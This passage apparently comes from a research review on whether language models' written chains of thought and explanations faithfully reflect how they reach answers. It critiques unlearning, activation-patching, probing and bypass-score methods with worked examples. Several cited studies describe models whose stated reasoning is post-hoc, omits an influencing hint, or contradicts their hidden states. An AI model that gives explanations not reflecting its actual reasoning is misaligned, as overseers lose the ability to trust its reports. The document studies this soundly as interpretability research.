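Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a large model has "detour paths" to an answer, such as a second fact that supports it. If so, a small difference between real steps and controls would not show that the chains are unfaithful.

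*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports direct evidence of backup routes for single facts. The researchers gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". At the layers they skipped, they inserted hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. For most of the facts tested, at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer. These backup sets were longer and extended deeper into the network than the sets the model normally uses.

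Both models in the experiment have about 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that redundancy grows with size. FUR also updates feed-forward layers throughout the network, so it may affect a backup copy of the same fact in other layers. It would be less likely to affect a different fact that supports the same answer, because the training never targets that fact.

The difference could also be small because the learning rate was too low to erase the steps from the 70B model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reused the learning rate from the 8B model instead of tuning it for the larger one. They measured how much unlearning changed the models' written reasoning with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words between two texts and is 1 when they use the same words. After unlearning a real step, the new chain had an overlap with the original of 0.456 for the 70B model and 0.446 for the 8B model,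 so the training changed both models' writing by about the same amount. This makes it less likely that the training was too weak in general, but a model can reword its chain without losing the fact in the unlearned step.

General research on unlearning has not settled whether information is harder to remove from large models. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), larger models retained unwanted information more strongly, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports similar levels of forgetting across model sizes. The method also seems to matter. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), one method lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score on facts about politicians only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while reversed training with a KL penalty, which is closer to FUR's method, lowered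 it to 29.4%.

### Which of FUR's conclusions survive

For the two smaller models, unlearning a real step changes the answer more often, on average, than unlearning either replacement text, and this is true on all four datasets. The content of a step therefore seems to affect the direct answer in at least some cases. The results for the 70B model do not support this conclusion.

A flip in a single chain is much weaker evidence than Tutek and colleagues suggested. With the 8B model, unlearning the irrelevant sentence produced 61% as many flips as unlearning the real steps, even though specificity was high, so the raw percentage of flips is not a safe lower bound on faithfulness. The FUR scores on hinted questions in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also need to be adjusted for chance flips.

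The claim that text editing underestimates faithfulness is also in doubt. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, subtracting the irrelevant-sentence rate leaves FUR with about 18%, nearly the same as add-a-mistake. On Sports and StrategyQA, FUR falls to about 10%, far below add-a-mistake at roughly 30%. The independence formula gives FUR higher rates, which keep it above add-a-mistake on the two science datasets in both smaller models.

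Text editing also needs a control. Paraphrasing can serve as a rough one because it changes the words but not the meaning. Tutek and colleagues found that paraphrases changed the 8B model's answer for only 1.6% to 2.6% of chains. They did not paraphrase each step separately, so this test had fewer chances to change the answer, but the low rates suggest that add-a-mistake needs a much smaller correction.

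This control also weakens the evidence from rewritten chains, which the paper took as a sign that unlearning had reached the model's reasoning. Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed what the models wrote too. The 8B model's new chains had a word overlap of 0.562 with the originals after this control, compared with 0.446 after unlearning the real reasoning steps. Word overlap does not show which answer a chain supports, so the comparison needed to test the paper's interpretation is still missing.

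### Newer tests and matched controls

Tutek and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. But their general framework requires controls to show that a change in behaviour comes from the intended intervention, and unlearning an irrelevant sentence is a natural one.

Sun and colleagues introduced a score, the share of steps that cause a flip, that removes the direct effect of chain length. If each step has a 5% probability of causing a flip by chance, the expected score is 5% for both five-step and ten-step chains. But the score still counts chance flips as faithful steps. Training a model to raise it could also reward less stable direct answers, and only running a control before and after training would reveal that. Sun and colleagues say they do not claim to verify that the measures they use are valid.

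A later study by an overlapping group includes matched controls, although it changes activations rather than weights. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden state just before a direct answer with the one just before an answer that followed a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They then removed from the direct run the features that were active in both states, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

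As controls, the researchers removed randomly chosen features that were active in only one of the two runs, matching the number of shared features removed. In another version, they also matched the size of the resulting change to the hidden state. These control removals had almost no effect, while removing the shared features had a large effect. General disturbance is therefore a much less likely explanation here than in FUR. Within each model family, the larger model also scored higher overall, up to 9 billion parameters, whereas in FUR the difference between real steps and controls shrank as models got larger.

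The two measures may disagree because Wang and colleagues do not test individual reasoning steps. They also keep only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers match, so some of the shared features may encode the chosen answer. Removing those features would lower that answer's probability even if the model had reached it in two unrelated ways.

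## Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Activation patching avoids the side effects of unlearning because it doesn't change the model's weights. In 2024, Yeo and colleagues used it in a measure called Causal Faithfulness, which scores the explanations that models give for their answers. They did this partly to avoid tests that rely on off-distribution text. The model writes these explanations after it has answered, so they are not chains of thought.

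These methods assume that an answer and its explanation should depend on the same parts of the input. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared the two using gradients, which show how sensitive an output is to each input word. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) made a similar comparison using Shapley values, in a test called CC-SHAP. Causal Faithfulness also compares the layers at which each part of the input has its effect.

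### How the score works

In one of Yeo and colleagues' examples, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The first contains "blue" and the second contains "red curtains", so the answer is "contradiction". The researchers create the corrupted text by changing "blue" to "red", which removes the conflict.

The method then uses the three runs of activation patching. The experimenter restores the clean state at each layer for each token from the changed word onwards, and records how much the probability of the original answer rises. This gives a matrix of indirect effects with one entry per token and layer. A second matrix contains the effects on the original explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens.

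With made-up numbers for two tokens and two layers, the matrices might contain these effects:

| Restored state | Effect on the answer | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "blue", early layer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "blue", late layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "red" before "curtains", early layer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "red" before "curtains", late layer | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Restoring the early state at "red" has no effect because that word is the same in both texts. By the late layer, attention has brought in information from "blue", so the state at "red" differs between the texts and restoring it can have an effect.

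The score is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers:

score = Σ(A × E) / (√ΣA² × √ΣE²)

A stands for the effects on the answer and E for the effects on the explanation. The products add up to 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.16. The square roots of the sums of squares are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for E, so the score is 0.16 / 0.21, or about 0.76. Tripling every effect on the explanation would leave the score unchanged, because cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the effects.

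Yeo and colleagues also calculate a version of the score that combines the layers for each token. In the example, the answer's effects become 0.8 and 0.3, the explanation's become 0.3 and 0.2, and the score rises to 0.97. Because the layers are combined, the score no longer reflects that the answer depends mostly on the early state at "blue" and the explanation does not.

### Noise or a real alternative question

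The effects depend on how the experimenter corrupts the text. Yeo and colleagues compared token replacement with the random (Gaussian) noise that Meng and colleagues had used. They tested both on ComVE, a dataset about whether statements make sense. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 chat model an illogical statement and asked it to confirm that the statement was illogical. With noise, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities. When the researchers replaced words to make the statement logical, the model moved to the other answer.

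The choice between adding noise and replacing tokens affects how a patch can be interpreted. If noise has disrupted the model's processing, restoring a state may raise the probability of the answer by repairing that disruption, whether or not the state carried the deciding fact. Token replacement gives the model an ordinary question with a different answer, so the patch has to restore the information that distinguished the two questions.

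The choice between noise and replacement can also change which parts of a network look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with both methods. The largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared with replacement. In a smaller model, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that noise had disrupted the heads' normal behaviour. They recommend replacement, though they do not dismiss all results obtained with noise.

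They also recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities, because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Causal Faithfulness uses probability instead.

Token replacement requires the new words to take up exactly as many tokens as the old ones, and Yeo and colleagues edited the key words by hand for two of their datasets. The method also can't be used to study positions before the edit, since those states are the same in both runs. For a 40-layer model and a text with 40 tokens after the edit, each output would need 1,600 patched runs.

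Replacement doesn't keep everything on-distribution either. To measure the effect on an explanation such as "the curtains cannot be both blue and red", the model has to assign a probability to those words in the corrupted run, where the text no longer mentions blue. The altered question is ordinary, but the model would be unlikely to write that explanation for it. The patched run also mixes states from two texts, a combination that may be unusual even if each text is normal.

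### The comparison with Shapley values

A Shapley value measures a token's contribution by adding it to many different subsets of the other tokens and averaging the change in the output. Most of these subsets are sentences with missing words. Yeo and colleagues argue that the resulting scores may reflect the model's reaction to strange text, and that CC-SHAP inherits this problem.

They tested the argument on ComVE with the same small chat model, using only cases where it judged both the illogical statement and its logical counterpart correctly. For each method, they counted how often the tokens that differed between the two statements had a higher average score than the rest. In the counterfactual cases, where the model read the logical statement, the differing tokens had the higher average about 12% of the time with Shapley values and nearly 95% of the time with patching.

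The gap is large, but patching has a strong built-in advantage in this comparison. Its two runs differ only because of the changed tokens, so at the input every other position has the same state in both runs, and restoring it has no effect. Those positions can matter only after attention has carried the difference to them. Shapley values lack this advantage because they measure the contribution of every token in the sentence, including words common to both versions.

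Yeo and colleagues accept that the changed tokens need not always score highest. But they find it inconsistent for a method to rank those tokens highly in the original statement and not in the edited one, where changing them reversed the answer. That is a reasonable concern about Shapley values, but the 95% figure does not independently confirm that patching finds the model's reasons.

### Scores for six models

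The main experiment used base and chat versions of Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Besides ComVE, it used CoS-E, which has commonsense questions with five options, and e-SNLI, which has sentence pairs like the one about the curtains. Each score comes from 100 examples per dataset, averaged over three random seeds. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, with the base model first and the chat model second.

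| Dataset | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 13 / 25 | 18 / 39 | 34 / 37 |
| e-SNLI | 8 / 11 | 26 / 41 | 34 / 39 |
| ComVE | −6 / 44 | 24 / 40 | 39 / 51 |

The chat model scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 15 points on average. The gap ranged from 3 to 50 points and was largest for the 2B models on ComVE, where the base model answered only 52% of the questions correctly. Yeo and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the chat models' additional training. However, they gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models none, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

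Causal Faithfulness scores also rose with size among the base models. The pattern was weaker for chat models, where the 27B model scored slightly below the 9B model on two of the three datasets. The CC-SHAP results differed, with all three scores for the 27B chat model lower than those for the base version. On ComVE, the 2B base model scored 82 under CC-SHAP and −6 under Causal Faithfulness.

Yeo and colleagues then compared the scores with plausibility, using GPT-4o to rate explanations from e-SNLI and ComVE on six criteria, such as clarity and sufficient detail. More plausible explanations tended to have higher Causal Faithfulness, especially on ComVE, although the researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Larger models also wrote better explanations, and chat models tended to score well on both measures. General ability could therefore raise both plausibility and Causal Faithfulness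 without either being a sign of the other.

### What shared dependence can establish

A model cannot use an explanation to reach its answer if it writes the explanation afterward. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates two properties. Explanatory faithfulness means that an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. Yeo and colleagues' measure concerns explanatory faithfulness, despite its name. It compares the causal effects of the question's hidden states on the answer and on the explanation.

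A match between the matrices does not establish even explanatory faithfulness. The model might answer "contradiction" through a crude shortcut that reacts to any mismatched pair of words, then explain that curtains cannot be two colours at once. Both outputs would depend on "blue" and "red", but for different reasons. The model could also work backwards from its answer. A person who was told that the sentences contradict each other and asked why would look for a conflict and find the same two words.

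Comparing layers may expose some of these cases, if the model processes the words at different depths when it answers and when it explains, but it doesn't show what the shared states represent. Wiegreffe and colleagues described agreement between an answer and its explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it. They noted that a large model could learn to answer and explain without relying on shared information.

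A direct test of a faithfulness measure would use models that give the same answer for different, known reasons. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds such a test by editing what models know. For example, one version of a model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For each version, a good measure should score the explanation that matches its edit higher than the one that matches the other version's edit.

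CC-SHAP often failed to identify the right explanation. For explanations written after the answer, it identified the right one in 34.5% to 89.8% of cases across four tasks and two models, where guessing would give 50%. Both extremes came from an analogy task on which the edits seem to have worked poorly. On the other three tasks, the range was 46.6% to 56.0%. Zaman and Srivastava did not test Causal Faithfulness, so it is unknown whether its layer information would help.

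A high Causal Faithfulness score therefore supports the narrow claim that, for one change to the question, the states that help restore the answer are largely the same states that help restore the wording of the explanation. A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation's matrix averages over all its words, including many that depend more on grammar than on the reason for the answer.

### Later versions and criticisms

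Cosine similarity may blur differences between explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared it with rank correlation, using two other ways of scoring input words. Cosine values were bunched together, while rank correlation better separated a model's more consistent explanations from its less consistent ones. Correct answers did not reliably come with more consistent explanations. Yeo and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to score higher, but a pattern across models need not hold for individual answers.

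In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied similar logic to explanations whose truth they could check. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. They then patched each token position and layer and compared the effects on the answer with the effects on the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 in a model whose explanations matched its current behaviour better than the older behaviour described in its training data, and 0.527 in a comparison model without this property. A moderate correlation can therefore occur without a close link between explanation and behaviour. Yeo and colleagues' scores have no comparable baseline.

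Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeuroFaith* that methods like Causal Faithfulness identify where computation happens but ignore what the hidden states mean. They instead test whether a concept named in the explanation can be decoded from the model's hidden states. For example, if a model says that the film *Persona* is linked to Sweden through its director, Ingmar Bergman, they try to decode "Ingmar Bergman". When the model's answer was correct, decoding succeeded for 48.4% of explanations from the 2B Gemma-2 model and 68.8% from the 27B model.

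Decoding a name shows that the model represents it, but not that the answer depends on it. For text classification, Bhan and colleagues therefore test for a causal effect by erasing a concept from the hidden states and measuring how much the answer's probability falls.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that a patching effect can be misleading without a control. The study added a sentence to each question saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then copied hidden states from the answering run into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. States from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option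 shifted them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had chosen.

When a control of this kind fails, Eftekharizadeh calls the link "not established", because the expert's opinion could still affect the explanation through states that the patch did not reach. Causal Faithfulness would need a similar control, such as patching in states from a text with an unrelated change, to separate effects specific to the deciding words from effects that any inserted state would produce.

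## Patching intermediate results in arithmetic

Causal Faithfulness can show that an answer and its explanation depend on the same hidden states, but not what those states represent. Their meaning is easier to establish in simple arithmetic, where the experimenter knows every intermediate value. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used such problems to find the point at which a model computes each value. They then swapped hidden states between problems to find out which states the answer depended on.

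### The problem and its chain

One of their problems is:

A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?

The model cannot work out A when it reads the first equation, because the equation for B comes later. The expected chain restates the problem and solves it in six steps:

1. A=1+B, copied from the problem
2. B=2+3, also copied
3. B=5, the result of that sum
4. A=1+B, copied again
5. A=1+5, with the value of B filled in
6. A=6, the answer

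This is a Level 3 problem on a five-level scale. Kudo and colleagues generated thousands of versions by changing the letters, digits and plus or minus signs, but they kept the layout fixed and every value to a single digit. Each token position therefore plays the same role in every version, which let them train a probe for each position and copy states from one problem to another.

The prompt included three solved examples to show the format. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote exactly the expected chain and answer for every test problem. So when the researchers later supplied the chain themselves, they used text the model would have written anyway.

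### When a value becomes readable

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a value from hidden states. Here it is a single linear map from the hidden state at position i and layer l to a digit d:

predicted digit = argmax over d of [W h(i, l) + b]

Each combination of position, layer and variable has its own W and b. For example, one probe might predict B from layer 12 at the first plus sign. Kudo and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets. Otherwise, a probe could have learned to match the state for "2+3" with the digit 5, and would seem to find a result that the model had never calculated.

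They then recorded the first position at which a probe on any layer was more than 90% accurate:

t*(v) = min { i : max over l of accuracy(i, l, v) > 0.9 }

Positions are counted from the start of the chain, so a negative t* means the value of the variable v was readable while the model was still processing the problem.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe in the problem statement read A with an accuracy of 17.9%, while the best probe in the chain reached at least 97%. For B, the accuracy rose from 50.5% to 100%. B first became readable at token 16 of the chain, the token before the 5 in "B=5". A became readable only in the last equation.

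The pattern was the same in all nine models, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Probe accuracy for A was between 17.8% and 26.0% before the chain and at least 93.2% during it. For five of the models, accuracy before the chain was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes found no signal and always predicted the most common digit.

The probes' high accuracy during the chain is less informative than it looks, because a language model computes the scores for its next token from its last hidden state with a nearly linear map, much like a probe. If the model is about to write the correct digit, a linear probe at that position should be able to read the digit too. The probes' failure to read A any earlier is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the model hadn't yet computed A, since a linear probe can miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form.

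### Readable values that the model does not use

A probe can also find a value that plays no part in the answer. Level 4 problems include an unneeded equation, such as C=4+5. Before the chain began, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was 43.7% for C and 47.7% for B, which the model does need. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it was 64.4% for C and 62.8% for B. Accuracy diverged only in the chain, where it rose to 100% for B and fell for C. The models therefore seem to have partly worked out both sums while reading the problem, although Kudo and colleagues took the low accuracy for C in Qwen2.5-7B as a possible sign that the model avoids calculating values it does not need.

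Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters sometimes wrote the wrong value for B in Level 3 problems. In many of these cases, the probes had read the correct value at an earlier token. In one, the probes correctly found 4, but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues do not know why this happens, but they suggest that the network may represent calculated digits and digits copied from the problem in similar ways, and confuse the two.

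Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a larger gap between what a classifier could read and what the model did. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on short theorems, each with a candidate proof and a rationale of about one sentence. The model had to write whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, would accept the proof. An additional training objective, called a consistency loss, shaped the rationale's hidden states so that a linear classifier could read the verdict from them. On the test examples, the classifier was always right, but the model wrote the correct verdict only 64% of the time, which is not much better than guessing between the two possible verdicts.

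Hidden states can contain correct information that the accompanying text contradicts. In a programming task, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained classifiers to read properties of a piece of code, such as its running time, from the hidden states of an explanation. The classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate, but the written explanations gave the right running time only about 18% of the time. In one case, the code sorted a list but the explanation described summing one. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on mismatched explanations, so the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary models. It does show that finding the right value in the hidden states at a reasoning step is not evidence that the step states the value or that the answer depends on it.

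### Swapping values between problems

To test whether the model uses the values, Kudo and colleagues turned to activation patching. They copied hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B from one Level 3 problem, the source, into a second problem. In their example, the two problems are:

| | Problem | Value of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A=1+B, B=2+4 | 6 | 7 |
| Patched problem | A=2+B, B=1+3 | 4 | 6 |

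Each patch covered all the tokens of one equation across four adjacent layers. The text has nine equations, three in the problem (counting "A=?") and six in the chain, and the model's 28 layers form seven groups of four, so there are 63 possible patches. The researchers supplied the second problem's own chain up to a chosen token and let the model write only that token. The success rate is the percentage of the 2,000 test problems in which the model wrote the value from the source, such as 7 instead of 6.

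They repeated this for three tokens. The table describes the results using the numbers from the original example, where B is 5 and A is 6.

| Token the model had to write | Patches with a strong effect | Patches with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in "B=5" | "B=2+3" in the chain | "B=2+3" in the problem |
| 5 in "A=1+5" | "B=5" in the chain | "B=2+3" in the problem or the chain |
| 6 in "A=6" | late equations in the chain | the problem statement |

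Patches within the same equation as the chosen token also worked, as expected. In the upper layers, the state just before the token already encodes what the model is about to write, so copying that state copies the answer.

The second row of the table shows how the model gets the 5 in "A=1+5". The model could add 2 and 3 again or take the result from "B=5". Patching the result had a strong effect and patching the sum did not, so Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model reads the stored result.

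These patches also meet the stricter sense of "used" from the first section, because a patch succeeds only if the model writes the correct digit for the source problem, not just any wrong digit.

The success rate for the final answer is harder to interpret, because the answer depends on two numbers. Suppose a patch replaces only the states for "B=1+3" in the problem with those for "B=2+4". If the model used the patched value of B, it would calculate 2+6 and answer 8. That would count as a failure because the source's answer is 7, even though the patch changed the result. Only the equation just before the answer, "A=1+6" in the source, contains both numbers. The strong dependence on the latest steps, which Kudo and colleagues call a recency bias, may therefore come partly from the layout of the chain and how they scored the patches.

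They also recorded how often the answer stayed the same, which would distinguish an answer of 8 from an unchanged 6. Both measures are shown as heat maps without a number for each patch, so the size of the smaller effects is uncertain. The first row of the table avoids the problem because the value of B depends on only one equation. Patching that equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, but patching its copy in the chain did have one.

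The results were broadly similar in other models, but in models outside the Qwen family and in the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, the problem statement had some direct influence on the value the model wrote for B.

### The chain against the problem statement

The problem statement has so little effect on the answer because the researchers supplied the chain. Normally the model copies the numbers from the problem into the chain, so a patch to the problem could change what it copies. With the chain fixed, the patch can affect the answer only directly, not through the written steps.

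Kudo and colleagues did not study the indirect route from the problem through the chain to the answer, so their result concerns only the direct influence of the problem statement once the chain is present. Each patch also covered only four layers, so the model could still have read the original numbers from the other layers. But patches of the same size worked when applied to the chain, which makes it less likely that the patches to the problem statement were too small.

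An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), describes the model's work as partly redundant because the model solves simple subproblems while first reading the problem but does not reuse the results when it writes the chain. The probe accuracy of 50.5% for B suggests that this early work was incomplete, which would help explain why the model does the sum again.

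The answer can still depend on the problem statement when there is a chain, depending on how much of the problem the chain repeats. The standard chain repeats both equations, so the model doesn't need the originals. Kudo and colleagues also tried a shorter chain, "B=5, A=6", which omits the 1 in "A=1+B". The model has to get the 1 from the problem, and it still answered 99.5% of the problems correctly.

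### Patching a rationale in a two-layer model

Ananthula and Kumarappan compared hidden states with the visible text in a transformer small enough to trace every route through its two layers. They trained it on artificial examples, each with one of eight hidden categories, a short rationale that indicated the category, and a final claim that named it. They also trained most versions of the model with the consistency loss, which made the category readable from hidden states.

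Each test used two examples from different categories. After one of the two layers, the researchers patched the rationale's hidden states from the first example into the second, then checked which category the model named. The table gives results for patching after the first layer (layer 0), with 64 pairs per version.

| Hidden states used in the consistency loss | Followed the patched states | Followed the visible text | Neither |
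|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Rationale | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Whole sequence | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Earlier tokens only | 73.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

In the versions with the consistency loss, the patched states usually determined the claim, even though the visible text pointed to another category. The 1.6% in the last row is a single pair, in which the model named a category that belonged to neither example. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest that the patch created an off-distribution state. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that a patched network can produce an answer that neither input would have produced.

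The model may have used the rationale's hidden states even in the cases where its claim followed the visible text. Before the patch, attention in the first layer carried information from the visible words to the position that produces the claim, and the patch could not remove it. The words outside the rationale also kept their original states, which could have influenced the claim.

When the researchers patched the rationale's hidden states after the second layer, which is the last, every version followed the visible text in every case. The network's structure guarantees this result. The model computes its claim from the hidden state at the token just before it, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry the patched states to that position. The patch therefore could not affect the claim, however heavily the model relied on the rationale's states earlier.

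The same problem can arise at any depth in a larger model. Once a value from a reasoning step has reached later tokens, changing the step's own states in higher layers may have no effect. A researcher who patched only those layers could wrongly conclude that the step was unused. Kudo and colleagues reduce this risk by patching every block of layers and, when comparing steps, using the block with the highest success rate.

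A value can affect the output even when a classifier fails to read it. In the version without the consistency loss, the classifier identified the category from the rationale only 8.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, yet patching the rationale still changed the claim in 31.3% of cases.

### How far the arithmetic results extend

Kudo and colleagues designed their problems so that the model would need to write a chain of reasoning steps, but most of the problems did not strictly require one. When the solved examples in the prompt gave only the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of Level 3 problems right without writing any steps, although it was more accurate with the chain.

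The probes were also more accurate on the problem statement in this setting, with a best accuracy of 40.8% for A and 69.1% for B, compared with 17.9% and 50.5% when the model was going to write a full chain. The model seems to compute more while reading the problem if the examples show that no chain will follow. The absence of an early answer in the main experiment is therefore partly a response to the format, not a fixed limit on what the model can do.

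The patching results are more informative in one respect because the model could often solve these problems without writing anything, yet its answer followed the chain when one was present. The chain was also unusually easy to follow. By the time the model had to give the answer, the text contained "A=1+5" and only one single-digit addition remained, so using that line took less work than solving the problem from the beginning.

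The researchers limit their conclusion to these controlled settings, although the paper's title is broader. Their chains follow a format set by the prompt, in which every equation contributes to the answer. Chains in ordinary language may include restatements, abandoned ideas and justifications for an answer the model was already likely to give. On questions that a model can answer from memory, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible, other researchers have used probes to predict the answer before the chain began.

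The experiments show that language models can use written steps according to their ordinary meaning, and they identify which steps carry the values in one kind of problem. They do not measure how often this happens elsewhere. All nine models date from 2024, and stronger models can do much longer calculations without writing anything. Such a model could easily work out most of a chain for two small sums itself, so the experiments don't settle whether it would still take the values from the text.

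## Swapping hidden states between runs with and without reasoning

Kudo and colleagues could copy hidden states from one problem to another because all their problems had the same layout. Most questions have no counterpart with a matching layout, so other researchers run a model twice on the same question, once with a chain of thought and once without, and move hidden states between the two runs. As with other patches, overwriting the chain's states tests whether they are necessary for the answer, and copying them into the run without reasoning tests whether they are sufficient.

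### Overwriting the chain's states

In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested whether the written reasoning steps are necessary for the answer in the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They wrote eight short prompts by hand, each in two versions. For example, one version has the question (23 + 17) × 3, the steps that give 40 and then 120, and the line "Final answer: 120". The other version has only the question and the final answer.

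At each layer, the researchers overwrote the hidden states at the reasoning chain's positions with states from the run without one. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. As a control, they overwrote an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain.

Let Δ_cot be the fall from patching the chain and Δ_ctrl the fall from patching the control positions, with either set to zero if the probability rises instead. The score, called CoT-mediated influence (CMI), is:

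CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

A very small constant replaces the denominator when both falls are close to zero. The researchers call 1 − CMI the bypass score and interpret a value of 1 to mean that the answer does not depend on the chain. The table gives the CMI for each prompt, averaged over layers and control samples.

| Question | Final answer in the prompt | CMI |
|---|---|---|
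| (23 + 17) × 3 | 120 | 0.080 |
| (15 − 7) × 4 | 32 | 0.000 |
| (9 + 8) × 2 | 38 (wrong) | 0.125 |
| Who is oldest, given two comparisons? | Alice | 0.367 |
| The same question | Bob (wrong) | 0.564 |
| What is in three mislabelled boxes? | the contents of each box | 0.000 |
| Paris is the capital of which country? | France | 0.000 |
| The same question | Paraguay (wrong) | 0.000 |

The average is 0.14. The paper's text gives a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, which do not match these figures. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that the model often produces its answer through a "bypass circuit" and that chains of thought are frequently decorative. They also tested ten questions about common misconceptions, this time overwriting the chain with noise, and no score exceeded 0.01.

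### Trying the formula with numbers

The CMI can be zero even when the answer plainly depends on the chain. These are made-up values, with natural logarithms:

| Fall from patching the chain | Fall from patching the control | CMI | Bypass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the first row, patching the chain makes the answer about 148 times less likely, but the score indicates a complete bypass because the control patch reduces its probability even more. In the last row, patching the chain lowers the answer's probability by only 5%, yet the score is the same as in the row above. The researchers discard very small effects, but the paper does not give the threshold.

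The score, CMI, depends only on the ratio of the two falls, r = Δ_cot / Δ_ctrl. It equals (r − 1) / (r + 1) when r is above 1, and zero otherwise. A score of 1 therefore means only that the control patch had no effect. Four of the eight prompts reach 1 at some layers, which the paper takes as evidence that the chain is strongly causal there, but the chain's effect could still be small.

Any patch can disturb the network, so comparing with control positions makes sense in principle, but these positions can include the question itself. In the Paris prompt with the correct answer, the chain has 16 words, counting "Let's think step by step", while the question and final answer together have 11. A control sample as large as the chain would therefore have to cover the whole question. Overwriting the question may well do more damage than overwriting the chain, even if the model uses the chain.

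This problem probably affects at least two of the four zeros. The three-boxes and "Paraguay" prompts both had large control effects, which the paper attributes to general fragility, but it still lists both as complete bypasses. It also suggests that the question-answering scores reflect recall from memory, which is an odd explanation for "Paraguay" because a model that recalled the fact would answer "France".

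Before any patching, the log-probability of "France" was −12.3, a probability of only about one in 220,000, even though the chain had just stated that Paris is the capital of France. The published prompts already contain the final answer, so the score may measure how likely the model is to write "France" a second time, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the model would have chosen the answer.

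Averaging over layers also lowers the score, because it includes layers where later tokens already contain the necessary information from the chain, as in Ananthula and Kumarappan's two-layer model. On StrategyQA, the strongest effects appeared in layers 0 to 2 of DialoGPT-large and in layers 18 to 24 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the models use the chain at different depths, but acknowledge that discarding small effects could have hidden an early contribution in Qwen.

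The test would be more informative if it reported the two falls separately and took its control positions from text irrelevant to the answer. As it stands, a high score is some evidence that patching the chain had a specific effect, but a score of zero does not establish that the model bypassed the chain. The model also did not write any of the eight chains, so the results are weak evidence of how it uses its own reasoning.

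### Moving one state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) worked in the opposite direction, with much larger models and ordinary generated chains of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, they gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

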